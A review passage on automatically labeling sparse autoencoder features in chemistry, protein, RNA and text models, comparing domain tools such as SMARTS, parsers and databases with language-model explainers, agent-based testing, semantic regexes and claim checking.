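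Chemists need domain tools more than protein researchers do. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) points out that chemistry has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, which gives proteins standardized functional labels backed by the literature.

### Scoring features against fragments

In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) used SMARTS to narrow thousands of features to a list that a person could inspect. They trained a 25-million-parameter model to write drug-like molecules one token at a time, then trained SAEs on each of its six layers. Their program finds every occurrence of a fragment, works out which tokens in the string belong to it, then scores and ranks the features.

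The score for one feature in one molecule is

(mean inside − mean outside) / (standard deviation + ε) × √(p(1 − p))

The two means are the feature's average activity on tokens inside and outside the fragment. The standard deviation is computed over all tokens, p is the share of tokens inside the fragment, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Varadi and colleagues describe the last factor as a weight that favors the most informative cases. It has a simpler interpretation. Let y be 1 on the fragment's tokens and 0 elsewhere, so that y has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). The covariance between y and the feature's activity is

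p(1 − p) × (mean inside − mean outside)

Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation between them:

(mean inside − mean outside) / standard deviation × √(p(1 − p))

Without ε, the score is therefore the ordinary correlation between the feature and a yes/no label, called the point-biserial correlation, and ranges from −1 to 1. If a feature has activity a on every fragment token and 0 elsewhere, the difference in means is a and the standard deviation is a√(p(1 − p)), so the score is 1 regardless of the fragment's size.

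A useful feature can still score well below 1. Varadi and colleagues found a feature that fires almost exclusively on the second nitrogen of urea groups, N–C(=O)–N. The model reads from left to right, so it can't identify a urea group until it reaches that nitrogen. Suppose the molecule has 20 tokens, the search marks the four urea atoms, and the feature has activity 1 on the last of them and 0 elsewhere. The mean activity is 0.25 inside the marked region and 0 outside it, and the standard deviation across all tokens is 0.218, so the score is (0.25 / 0.218) × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.46. As in the tyrosine recombinase example, a precise feature scores lower because it fires on only part of the labeled region.

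The score also doesn't penalize a feature for firing in molecules that lack the fragment, because it compares positions within one molecule and p = 0 when the fragment is absent. If the fragment were a urea group, a feature that fired on every nitrogen in every molecule would be penalized only for the other nitrogens in molecules that contain urea groups.

Varadi and colleagues compared the best SAE feature for each of 31 fragments with the best direction from three alternatives. These were the raw activations, a random rotation of them, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The SAE won on 25 fragments and PCA did better on the other six, so their statement that SAE features "consistently" score higher goes a little too far. These are some of the scores:

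| Fragment | SAE | PCA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine on an aromatic ring | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nitrile | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Fluorine on an aromatic ring | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Carboxylic acid | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Amide | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Isopropyl | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ketone | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The SAE did best on fragments with a distinctive atom or bond, and worst on some made of very common atoms. Random directions matched PCA on the amide, isopropyl and ketone groups, so PCA's high scores there don't show that it found anything special.

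The raw activations scored 0.00 on all 31 fragments. This is hard to believe, because rotating the activations raised the score to as much as 0.49 without adding any information. The raw baseline probably has an error or used a different method, so the comparisons with PCA and random rotation are more useful.

A feature that detects a chemical group should respond to that group in any spelling of the molecule. SMARTS also lets researchers test this, unlike a text search, because it ignores how the string is written. Varadi and colleagues compared the features active on two spellings of the same molecule. For their largest SAEs, the average overlap was 0.993 in the first layer and 0.220 in the last, where 1 means identical sets. The other spellings were unlike the model's training data, which contained only canonical strings. Even so, a SMARTS label on a late-layer feature may hold only for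 canonical strings.

### Whole molecules and single atoms

SMI-TED, a chemical model from IBM, compresses each molecule into a single list of 768 numbers. Its features therefore fire on whole molecules, and the search tool only has to check whether a group is present. Cohen and colleagues tested how well individual features and individual neurons predicted 14 functional groups.

The gap between the best feature and the best neuron was widest for rare groups. For nitrates, which appear in 0.1% of the training molecules, the best feature had an F1 of 1.000 and the best neuron 0.056. For thiols, the scores were 0.900 and 0.135. The gap was narrower for common groups such as hydroxyls, which appear in 39.6% of molecules, where the scores were 0.838 and 0.654. The best feature and the best neuron were nearly equal only for carbonyl groups and alkyl carbon. Alkyl carbon appears in 88.3% of molecules,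 and the scores were 0.945 and 0.938. But labeling every molecule as containing alkyl carbon would also score 0.938, so the neuron may have detected nothing.

The scores for rare groups are probably too high. Cohen and colleagues split their data into five parts and reported the highest F1 from any part, not the average. They also had eight times as many features as neurons to choose from. Scores such as 1.000 and 0.667 for groups found in about one molecule in a thousand suggest that each part contained only a few positive examples. Still, these choices are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.900 and 0.135.

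One SMI-TED feature fired on three compounds that act on the three main types of opioid receptor. The largest structure they share also appears in 247 other molecules, so Cohen and colleagues conclude this structure alone can't explain the feature. If they are right, no simple SMARTS label would fit. However, they found the feature by searching for the one whose active molecules shared the most biological targets, and two of the three compounds are close relatives, so the shared targets could easily be a coincidence.

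Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, studied MolFormer, which has separate activations for each token. They started with 533 SMARTS patterns from the chemistry toolkit RDKit and added a version of each pattern for every atom in it, for a total of 2,473. A program generated another 2,483 patterns from combinations of an atom and its neighbors that appeared in more than 10 molecules in the data. A database of experimental findings can't be expanded this way, because each new record takes someone's work.

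The patterns for single atoms solve the problem with the urea feature, which would match "second nitrogen of a urea group" almost perfectly even though it matches "urea group" poorly. The difference between the two matches is especially large under Kenneth and colleagues' scoring rule, which counts a substructure as found only if the feature fires on all of its atoms. By contrast, Simon and Zou's rule counts a protein domain as found if the feature fires anywhere in it.

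Kenneth and colleagues used half of a set of 500,000 molecules to find matches with an F1 of at least 0.5 and the other half to check them. Features in early layers tended to match single elements, while later ones more often matched an atom in a particular setting. Matches to whole substructures showed no clear trend across layers. MolFormer apparently does not need a separate feature for every functional group. Carboxylic acids and amides share a feature for the C=O pair, and other features respond to the C–O or C–N bond that distinguishes them.

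### Grammar, syntax trees and board positions

Some of MolFormer's features have more to do with the notation than with chemistry. SMILES has a strict grammar, so Kenneth and colleagues could sort its tokens into atoms, bonds, ring digits, branch parentheses and breaks between separate molecules with a few text patterns. They labeled a feature with one of these types if its firings were concentrated enough. The usual measure is the sum of the squared shares. With 80% of firings on atoms and 20% on bonds, the sum is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which passes their cutoff of 0.6. (The formula in the paper subtracts this sum from 1, which would reward mixed features and is presumably a slip.)

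Simple programs also described features that SMARTS can't express. One fires on closing parentheses, strongly near the start of the string and more weakly toward the end. Another fires on nearly everything except carbon. Kenneth and colleagues aren't sure what the second kind is for and suggest it may be a side effect of a small SAE. Varadi and colleagues also studied SMILES grammar, but they removed the parts of their model that match ring digits to test what those parts do.

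Parsers extend this approach to ordinary language and computer code. A part-of-speech tagger marks each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. A dependency parser links each word to the one it depends on and names the relation. In "The nurse thanked the doctor", it marks "nurse" as the subject of "thanked" and "doctor" as the object. To label a feature, a researcher runs the parser over a large body of text, matches the parser's words to the model's tokens, and scores how well each category matches the feature's firings.

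Suppose a text contains 1,000 nouns, 400 of which are subjects. A feature fires on 300 of the nouns, including 270 subjects, and on nothing else.

Noun: precision = 300 / 300 = 1.0; recall = 300 / 1,000 = 0.30; F1 = 0.46

Subject: precision = 270 / 300 = 0.90; recall = 270 / 400 = 0.675; F1 = 0.77

"Subject" is the better label. Someone reading the feature's top examples might well have stopped at "noun", because every example would be one.

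Parsers for English are less reliable than a SMARTS search. They are usually statistical models trained on hand-annotated sentences, and they make mistakes, especially on text unlike their training data. So the label "absent" means only that the parser didn't find the relation. A feature could score badly because the language model interpreted a sentence correctly and the parser didn't.

Programming languages don't have this problem, because their grammar is exact. A compiler or interpreter turns code into a syntax tree, which records what each piece of code does in the program. In Python, the word "for" can begin a loop or form part of a list comprehension, which builds a list in a single line. The syntax tree always distinguishes the two, which a text search can't do reliably. The tree also separates a function call from the same characters inside a comment or a quoted string.

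In board games, labels can also describe something that isn't written in the input. A model trained on chess games may receive only a list of moves, but a chess program can replay them and compute where every piece stands after each one. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are 768 possible labels of the form "white knight on f3", and the program can check each of them at every move. If the knight moved to f3 ten moves ago and hasn't left, a feature for that fact should still be active, even though the latest moves don't include it. A language model explainer would have to work out the whole position from the move list before it could identify the pattern.

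A parser's labels don't capture what a text is about. "The bank raised its rates" and "The school raised its fees" have the same grammatical structure, so a finance feature would only poorly match the parser's labels for various kinds of noun. The labels also don't capture tone or intent. "Great, another delay" is probably sarcastic and "Great, another win" probably isn't, but they parse identically. "How do I open this lock?" has the same structure whether a homeowner or a burglar asks it.

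Exact tools for code and chess have similar limits. A syntax tree records that a function loops over a list and swaps items, but not that it's meant to sort them or that it contains a bug. A board position doesn't include the plan behind a move. Researchers can write extra programs to detect some of these ideas, such as whether a king is under attack, but only after someone has thought of the idea and defined it precisely. Nobody has a definition of sarcasm that a simple program could apply.

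## The case for language model explainers

A language model can describe a feature without anyone listing the possible descriptions or defining concepts such as sarcasm in advance. Given twenty passages that activate the feature, it might generate "sarcastic passages", "passages from disappointed customers", or "passages that praise something in order to complain about it". A description can also combine conditions, such as "the word 'lock' in program code, but not in sentences about doors", which few fixed lists of terms would include.

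Supporters of this method also like that it carries over from one kind of model to another. A chemist's SMARTS patterns can't label the features of a DNA model, but an explainer needs only examples that a language model can read. The explainer's label is a sentence, so a biologist or a programmer can understand it without learning a special notation. In principle, the method could also label features that Swiss-Prot and JASPAR don't cover.

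### Writing a description from examples

In the standard procedure, researchers run the model on a large collection of inputs and record how strongly each feature fires on each token. For each feature, they keep the inputs where it fires most strongly and, ideally, some where it fires less strongly and some where it doesn't fire. They mark the tokens where the feature fires and ask a language model what the firing examples have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, also uses the output words that a feature makes more or less likely (Han, Xu and colleagues, *SAGE*, 2025).

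Examples that don't activate a feature are easy to neglect. Suppose the examples that most strongly activate a sarcasm feature are mostly remarks about late trains, such as "Great, another delay." Both "sarcasm" and "complaints about delays" would fit them. If a sincere complaint about a delay doesn't activate the feature, the explainer can rule out the second description, but only if it is given that example.

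### Scoring the description

Researchers measure a description's fidelity by giving a language model the description and some new inputs, without the measured activity, and asking it to predict that activity.

One version asks for a number from 0 to 10 for every token. Here are some invented values for the sarcasm feature:

| Token | Great | , | another | delay | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
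| Predicted activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The feature is silent on "Great" because the model hasn't yet read the rest of the remark. The usual score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the measurements a:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the averages, both equal to 2, so r = 60 / √(80 × 48) = 0.97. With the description "words of praise", the predicted 10 would be on "Great" instead, and r would fall to −20 / √(80 × 48) = −0.32. But "complaints about delays" would also score 0.97 on this sentence. The score can distinguish two descriptions only if the test includes inputs for which their predictions differ.

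Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. The results are now mostly of historical interest, because both models are long out of date and many neurons are polysemantic, so no short description could have fitted them well. But Bricken and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE features later that year, and most automated labeling of text models still follows it.

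Predicting a number for every token is slow and takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues made large-scale scoring practical by giving the scoring model easier tasks. In their "detection" test, the model reads a description and several passages, then picks the passages where the feature should fire. If it sees 50 firing and 50 silent passages, and picks 45 of the first and 10 of the second, it has classified 85 of the 100 correctly, compared with about 50 for guessing. In a related test, "fuzzing", some of the words in each passage are highlighted, and the model judges whether those words activate the feature. Fuzzing can catch a description that identifies the right topic but the wrong words.

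### Describing protein features

Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, as the explainer for ESM-2's features because Swiss-Prot terms left most of them unlabeled. They chose 1,200 features at random, excluding any that fired strongly on too few proteins.

For each feature, Simon and Zou gave Claude a table of about 40 proteins. They chose two proteins from each tenth of the feature's activity range, more from the top tenth, and ten in which the feature was inactive. The table listed the feature's peak activity in each protein and the residues where it was most active. It also included each protein's Swiss-Prot metadata, such as its name, sequence, family and known sites, along with written notes on its function. Simon and Zou asked Claude for a description as short as possible but sufficient to predict the feature's activity in other proteins.

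They then gave Claude the description and a separate set of proteins, and asked it to predict the feature's peak activity in each protein, from 0 to 1. The median correlation between the predicted and measured peaks was 0.72. Claude had the Swiss-Prot metadata both when describing the features and when predicting their activity, so the correlation reflects both the descriptions and the metadata.

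The best description among the published examples, with a correlation of 0.98, was for a feature that fires on the Nudix box, a short metal-binding motif in a family of enzymes. Swiss-Prot already has a term for this motif. A more interesting feature matched no Swiss-Prot concept. Claude described it as firing on glycine, alanine and proline residues where glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, bind the molecule that supplies the sugar. That description had a correlation of 0.80.

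Most of the proteins that activated the glycosyltransferase feature had no recorded binding sites. The evidence that they were glycosyltransferases was in Swiss-Prot's written notes. A matching program can't calculate an F1 score against written notes, but a language model can read and use them, which gives it an advantage even when both methods start from the same database. Simon and Zou then used the feature to suggest where the missing binding sites might be, although nobody has confirmed those suggestions in a laboratory.

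The correlation between each feature's Swiss-Prot score and the accuracy of Claude's description was only 0.11, so Claude did nearly as well on features that matched the database poorly as on those that matched it well. This supports using an explainer on features that Swiss-Prot can't label.

The glycosyltransferase example is weaker support for the idea that explainers can describe patterns unknown to biologists, because the group is well studied and Claude had notes about it. A better test is a feature for the hexapeptide beta helix, a coil in the protein chain built from repeats of six amino acids. Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate this structure, and it occurs in proteins with many different functions. Claude's description identified the structure, but its predictions were less accurate than for the other features Simon and Zou illustrate. They suggest the variety of proteins made prediction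 harder.

In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral and colleagues (2025) also studied ESM-2, extracting features for whole proteins as well as for single amino acids. According to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they expanded 480 neurons to 20,000 units in one case and used Claude to interpret the result. Many features corresponded to particular protein families or functions, such as the NAD kinases. Whole-protein features are probably easier for a language model to describe, because most of what biologists write about a protein concerns the whole molecule.

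A prose label can also be more specific than any available term. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) combined language model descriptions with structural comparisons and matches to more than 20 annotation sources, and found that some features represent finer patterns than existing protein annotations do. Even a much larger database would therefore label some features too broadly.

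### Agents that test their own descriptions

In the standard procedure, the explainer writes its description once and gets no feedback on whether it is correct. SAGE, a system of language model agents for labeling features in text models, lets the explainer run experiments. All of its agents use OpenAI's GPT-5.

In SAGE, an agent reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes several explanations. It is told to include at least one claim about what should not activate the feature. Another agent writes short test sentences, and SAGE runs them through the model under study to measure how strongly they activate the feature. Depending on the result, the agents accept the explanation, reject it, revise it, or keep it and try a different test. They can accept more than one explanation, which helps when a feature responds to several unrelated things.

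One feature in Qwen3-4b, a small open model from Alibaba, shows why this helps. Neuronpedia described it as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested the description and found that the feature activated on the ending of "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't".

SAGE also narrowed a label for a feature in Gemma 2. Neuronpedia had described the feature as firing on mentions of multithreading synchronization, the methods that stop parts of a program from interfering with each other. SAGE confirmed that the feature fired on locks in Python, C++ and Java code, but found that it didn't fire on "He turned the lock on the door". The revised label includes both results.

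Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three language models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same starting examples.

Han and colleagues measured generative and predictive accuracy. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the description alone. A sentence counts as a success if the feature's activity reaches more than half the highest level seen in the ten starting examples. Predictive accuracy is the token-by-token correlation described above, but each prediction is an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the scoring model gives each one, rather than the model's single best guess. If the model gives a 60% probability to 10 and 40% to 5, the prediction is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

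Averaged over the 12 layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method to 0.59 with SAGE. The largest gain was in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, where generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Predictive accuracy rose much less, from an average of 0.64 to 0.71, and didn't change in one layer of Qwen3-4b.

Generative accuracy favors SAGE because its agents revise their descriptions using almost the same test, writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature. Predictive accuracy is a fairer comparison because it uses held-out text that neither method wrote. With only ten features per layer, the result for any single layer could be partly luck. Still, SAGE's predictive accuracy was at least as high as the baseline's in every layer, and the "can't" example shows a kind of error that more experiments can fix.

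The experiments take a lot of compute. SAGE used about 26,500 tokens of language model text per turn, and a feature can take many turns. That seems worthwhile for a few features that matter to an investigation, but it would be hard to justify for all the features in a large text model.

### Agents on a whole protein dictionary

Agents have nevertheless labeled one full dictionary for a protein model. On May 27, 2026, the nonprofit research organization Biohub released new protein models and data (Biohub, 2026), including an SAE for ESMC and descriptions of its 16,384 features.

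The published table, *ESMC SAE Features*, contains a short summary, a longer description, a category and a list of example protein families for each feature. The descriptions range from a few words to about 3,500 characters. The entry for feature 0 describes a metal-binding segment that takes part in phosphate chemistry. According to the entry, the feature fires mainly on the Nudix box and less on similar acidic motifs. A single Swiss-Prot term couldn't express that ranking.

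The entry also gives the Nudix box as a formal pattern, E(x)7E(x)11EE, which means a glutamate, any seven residues, another glutamate, any eleven residues and then two glutamates. A short program could find all occurrences and compare them with the feature's activity, so at least part of this description would be easy to test.

The labels cover a wide range of biology. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* counts 3,096 features for structural motifs, 2,984 for sites that bind other molecules, 1,938 for membranes and 1,431 for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Only 269 are for sequence motifs, the kind of pattern a simple text search could find.

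Biohub's agents work from sequences and also relate the features to known biology from protein databases, as Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* explains. Yoo's slides about the preprint *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, which have the same title, give more detail. The GPT-5 agents receive the Swiss-Prot proteins that activate a feature most strongly, along with functional annotations and the positions of helices and sheets. They propose a description, check it, and repeat this using several splits of the data and held-out proteins.

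Testing on held-out proteins is a sensible check, but neither Yoo nor the model card, Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a figure for how accurate the final descriptions are. So a user can't tell how many of the 16,384 descriptions passed comfortably, or what happened to features for which the agents found no good description.

The enzyme study offers some indirect support. Researchers looked for the ESMC features that best distinguish each major class of enzyme. For hydrolases, which break chemical bonds using water, the top feature's description mentioned the catalytic triad, three residues that do this work in many hydrolases. For oxidoreductases, it mentioned a fold that binds NAD, a molecule that carries electrons in such reactions. These descriptions make biochemical sense. However, both the enzymes and the annotations that the agents used came from Swiss-Prot, so the agreement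 is weaker evidence than it would be with independent data. The study's main result, 78.9% accuracy at predicting an enzyme's subclass, relied on the features' activity rather than their descriptions, so it isn't evidence that the descriptions are correct.

Biohub has a practical reason to describe all the features. *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* presents the features as a way to find functional relatives of a protein that has no database annotations. A researcher with an unfamiliar protein can see which features fire on it and read their descriptions. Even if some descriptions are wrong, they can help the researcher decide what to test first, unlike a list of feature numbers.

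### Training a model to describe a direction

All of these methods need examples, and collecting them means running a model over a large body of data for every new SAE. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step for text models by giving the explainer only the feature's direction, d_i in the SAE equation.

They add the direction to a language model's own activations while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation. For each token in part of the request, the activations h become

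h + α n v

Here v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations across those tokens, and α sets the strength. If the average length is 50 and α is 0.2, Meng and colleagues add a vector of length 10. The remaining layers then process the changed activations, and the model writes its explanation.

An ordinary language model is very bad at this. Meng and colleagues therefore trained the layers after the injection point on up to 48,000 features with existing Neuronpedia descriptions. They first used another language model to remove descriptions that the examples didn't support well. To test the trained model, they asked a language model judge whether its explanations of new features agreed with Neuronpedia's. These are the results for Google's Gemma 3 27B, with the direction added at layer 16:

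| Training descriptions | Standard test set | Stricter test set | Stricter test set, features prioritized in SAE training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The "stricter" test sets contain only features whose Neuronpedia descriptions passed a higher quality standard. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 descriptions, so the training seems to draw on an ability that the model largely had already. With 12,000 training descriptions, agreement on the standard test set was 48.1% for injection at layer 16 but only 24.5% at layer 53. Fewer layers remain after layer 53 to turn the direction into words, although the features at that layer may also be harder to explain.

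Meng and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages measure agreement with Neuronpedia's descriptions, not correctness. Those descriptions came from the ordinary example-based method, so the trained model could learn that method's mistakes and score well by repeating them. It could also score worse for giving a better description. In one case, Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's was "forever", which was more accurate because the feature's strongest activity was consistently on that word.

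Other experiments suggest that the model does more than recall familiar labels. When Meng and colleagues added a direction for love and enthusiasm to one for coffee, the model's explanation was "love of coffee". They selected this example, so it doesn't show how often such combinations work. A test on another SAE, with a smaller dictionary for the same layer, is more convincing. The model explained that SAE's features without further training, and its agreement with Neuronpedia was 64.4% on the standard test set.

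Once trained, this kind of explainer takes much less compute to use on a new SAE, because it needs no examples. It can also explain features from a different language model through an adapter, a linear map between the two models' activations. With an adapter, the 27B model explained features from Gemma 3 1B slightly better than a 1B model trained for the task, but it explained features from Gemma 3 4B worse than the trained 4B model.

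Protein models would be a harder case. Meng and colleagues trained each adapter by running the same text through both models and matching their activations token by token. ESM-2 can't process English, and protein sequences are very unusual input for Gemma, so an adapter between the two would have little useful data to learn from. For now, an explainer for protein features still needs examples, and those in the work by Simon and Zou and by Biohub also need protein databases.

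## The case for using tools to constrain or check a language model

A database and a language model can be used together. Simon and Zou gave Claude records from Swiss-Prot, and Biohub did the same with its GPT-5 agents. People who favor this combination point out that a language model writes fluently whether or not it is right, and that a database, though it can't write explanations itself, can be used to catch the model's errors.

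Researchers can combine tools with a language model in several ways, each of which prevents different mistakes. They can run a tool before the model writes, so that the model has facts to work from. They can require the answer in a formal language, which rules out vague sentences. Or they can let the model write freely and then look up each of its claims.

### Tool output in the prompt

A language model might need to be given some facts in advance, such as the structure of an RNA strand. The strand folds back on itself. Two stretches that pair up form a stem, and the unpaired bases at the end of a stem form a hairpin loop. The same short sequence can have different functions in a stem and in a loop, so an explainer given only the sequence would have to guess the structure.

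In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) trained SAEs on six layers of RiNALMo, an RNA model with 650 million parameters. To label the features, they used 2,000 RNAs from bpRNA-90, a dataset that marks each base with a letter for its place in the fold, such as S for stem or H for hairpin loop. For each feature, they recorded the number of RNAs it fired on, the families of those RNAs, the base composition of the active stretches, the most common two- and three-letter sequences, and the average position along the strand. They then gave GPT-5 these statistics, along with example stretches, their structure letters and a list of 34 known RNA motifs.

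GPT-5 was prompted to use only this information, to report a sequence pattern and a structural setting together, and to flag ambiguous evidence. It could also describe a pattern that wasn't on the list. It labeled one feature "GC-rich, stem helix", with about 75% of the feature's activity in stems. Another feature fired on runs of A, with at most about 40% of its activity in any one kind of structure, and GPT-5 noted in the label that no structure dominates.

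These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common each structure is. GPT-5 labeled one feature "Poly-U, stem helix" because about 50% of its activity was in stems. If half of all bases in the test RNAs were in stems, a feature unrelated to structure would also score 50%. If only 10% of bases were in hairpin loops, the 40% figure for runs of A in hairpin loops would be four times the chance level. The prompt didn't include these background frequencies, so GPT-5 couldn't correct for them.

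The motif list has a similar problem, because it supplies names and GPT-5 has to work out whether a stretch fits one. Some of these motifs are easy to search for, such as the GNRA tetraloop, a four-base loop of G, any base, A or G, and then A. None of the 15 labels that Kim and Nam publish as examples names a motif from the list. A motif search would have shown whether those features don't detect any of the motifs or GPT-5 missed them.

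The amount of information in a prompt can affect how accurately a model answers. Lee, Jourdain and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis*, asked GPT-4o-mini 34 questions about the output of scientific software for fluid flow and topology. It answered 41% correctly unaided, 56% when a lookup returned an entire reference file, and 91% when the prompt contained only the relevant fact from that file. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones are probably better at finding a fact in a long prompt. Still, it would be easy to search for the RNA motifs first and give GPT-5 only the matches.

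Tools can also describe inputs that nobody has studied. In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) labeled neurons in ESM-2 without an SAE. They gave GPT-4.1-nano the proteins that activated each neuron most strongly, along with their database descriptions and properties, such as electric charge, that software had calculated from their sequences. One label was for highly charged proteins with a lot of beta-sheet.

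GPT-4.1-nano wrote several candidate labels for each neuron. A second model used each candidate to predict the neuron's activity on held-out proteins, and Banerjee and colleagues kept the candidate whose predictions had the highest correlation with the actual activity. This can eliminate a label that fits the neuron's top examples but also fits thousands of proteins that don't activate it. However, this method selects a label even if all the candidates are bad, so each label should be reported with its score.

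Putting tool output in the prompt mainly prevents errors that come from missing information. The explainer can still misread the facts or add to them. Kim and Nam therefore compared some labels, mainly for stems and hairpins, with where the features fired on known RNA structures. This comparison could reveal a misreading by GPT-5, but it would not reveal an error in the annotations GPT-5 saw if the known structures come from those same annotations. Kim and Nam call their method exploratory and say that isolated spikes of activity in long RNAs are hard to distinguish from noise.

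### Answers in a formal language

Boggust and colleagues designed their pattern language, semantic regexes, after looking through thousands of text-model features by hand. The name comes from regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns of characters. A semantic regex can also refer to meaning. It has three basic units, called primitives:

| Primitive | Example | What it matches |
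|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words in the category, such as "red" and "blue" |

Modifiers combine or restrict the primitives. Writing two primitives side by side means the second must follow the first, a vertical bar between them means "or", and a question mark makes a primitive optional. A context modifier limits a pattern to one subject. For example, `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".

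One feature in GPT-2 fires on times followed by "p.m." An ordinary explainer described it as "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". Someone could take this to mean any time in the evening, and one participant in a user study did. To translate it, "reference to time" becomes a field, because many different times would fit. The letters "p.m." become a symbol, because they have to appear exactly, and they come second:

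`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

"3:30 p.m." fits this pattern, but "half past seven in the evening" doesn't. The feature for locks in program code, which SAGE's agents needed several experiments to identify, could be written as `@{:context programming:}([:lexeme lock:])`.

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two free-text methods on 100 features per layer from GPT-2 and Gemma 2. One free-text method marks the active words in running text, and the other lists every token with its activity. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all of the descriptions. These are the averages for one of the two Gemma SAEs:

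| Test | Semantic regex | Free text from marked words | Free text from token lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language, but their results only partly support this. Semantic regexes did about as well as the better free-text method on clarity, which measures whether texts written from a description activate the feature more than random texts do. On detection and fuzzing, they scored 5 to 9 points lower across the three SAEs. Part of the gap may be due to the better free-text method using 20 examples per feature while the semantic regex method used 10. Using the larger GPT-4o on a sample of GPT-2 features narrowed the detection gap slightly, to 0.82 for semantic regexes against 0.86 for free text.

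The advantages in length and consistency are clearer. The median semantic regex was 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better free-text method and 55 for the other. When Boggust and colleagues described the same feature repeatedly from different random examples, the semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 0% and 12.2% for the free-text methods. Long sentences are at a disadvantage on this measure because any paraphrase counts as a mismatch, but exact repetition is useful for finding duplicate features. For example, two Gemma features in different layers both fired on the word "Advertisement" and received the same semantic regex, while their prose labels differed.

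In a user study, 24 AI practitioners read descriptions of GPT-2 features, written as either semantic regexes or prose. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. On 9 of 12 features, they separated the activating phrases from the near misses at least as well with semantic regexes as with prose. Extra detail in the prose sometimes misled them. One feature activated on "expected to", but its prose label also mentioned anticipation of future events. A participant therefore wrote a sentence about the meaning of the phrase "expected to" as a near miss, and it activated the feature strongly.

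Prose descriptions worked much better for two features. One of them fired on days of the week within full sentences, and people who saw only `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote "Monday" by itself, which barely activated the feature. Boggust and colleagues had chosen features whose descriptions were accurate in both formats, so the study tests how well people understand a correct label, not how often the method produces one.

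Requiring labels to be written in a formal language removes padding and some ambiguity, but a well-formed label can still be false. GPT-4o-mini wrote `[:field musician:]` for a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians. That label wrongly implies that the word "guitarist" would activate the feature. A program can check a symbol exactly, but a language model or a person must decide whether "noon" belongs to the field "time".

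Researchers who study scientific models could avoid that last problem by asking for labels in a language that a program can run, such as SMARTS for molecules. The program could then search millions of inputs and calculate an F1 score, which would usually be low for a false label. Biohub's pattern for the Nudix box is already written this way. The approach wouldn't help with a feature that has no exact pattern, and a language model might give it a pattern that doesn't fit.

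### Looking up each claim

*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on GPT-4 that names the biological process shared by a list of genes. The language model writes an answer first, and the system then checks it against databases. The system does not label model features.

GeneAgent's task is close to labeling a feature in a single-cell model. GeneAgent could start from the same lists of 20 genes that Kendiukhov used for Geneformer's features. But it would have no information about how strongly each gene activates the feature, which cells the activity came from, or which similar genes do not activate it.

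GeneAgent works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 drafts a process name and several paragraphs about what the genes do.
2. GeneAgent turns the draft into short claims, such as the claim that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes take part in a certain signaling pathway.
3. It uses the gene names in each claim to query some of its 18 databases. Some of the queries run enrichment tests on the whole list, and others retrieve records about single genes. GeneAgent then marks the claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, and gives the evidence.
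4. It revises the name and the paragraphs, then checks the claims in the revised paragraphs and the name a second time.

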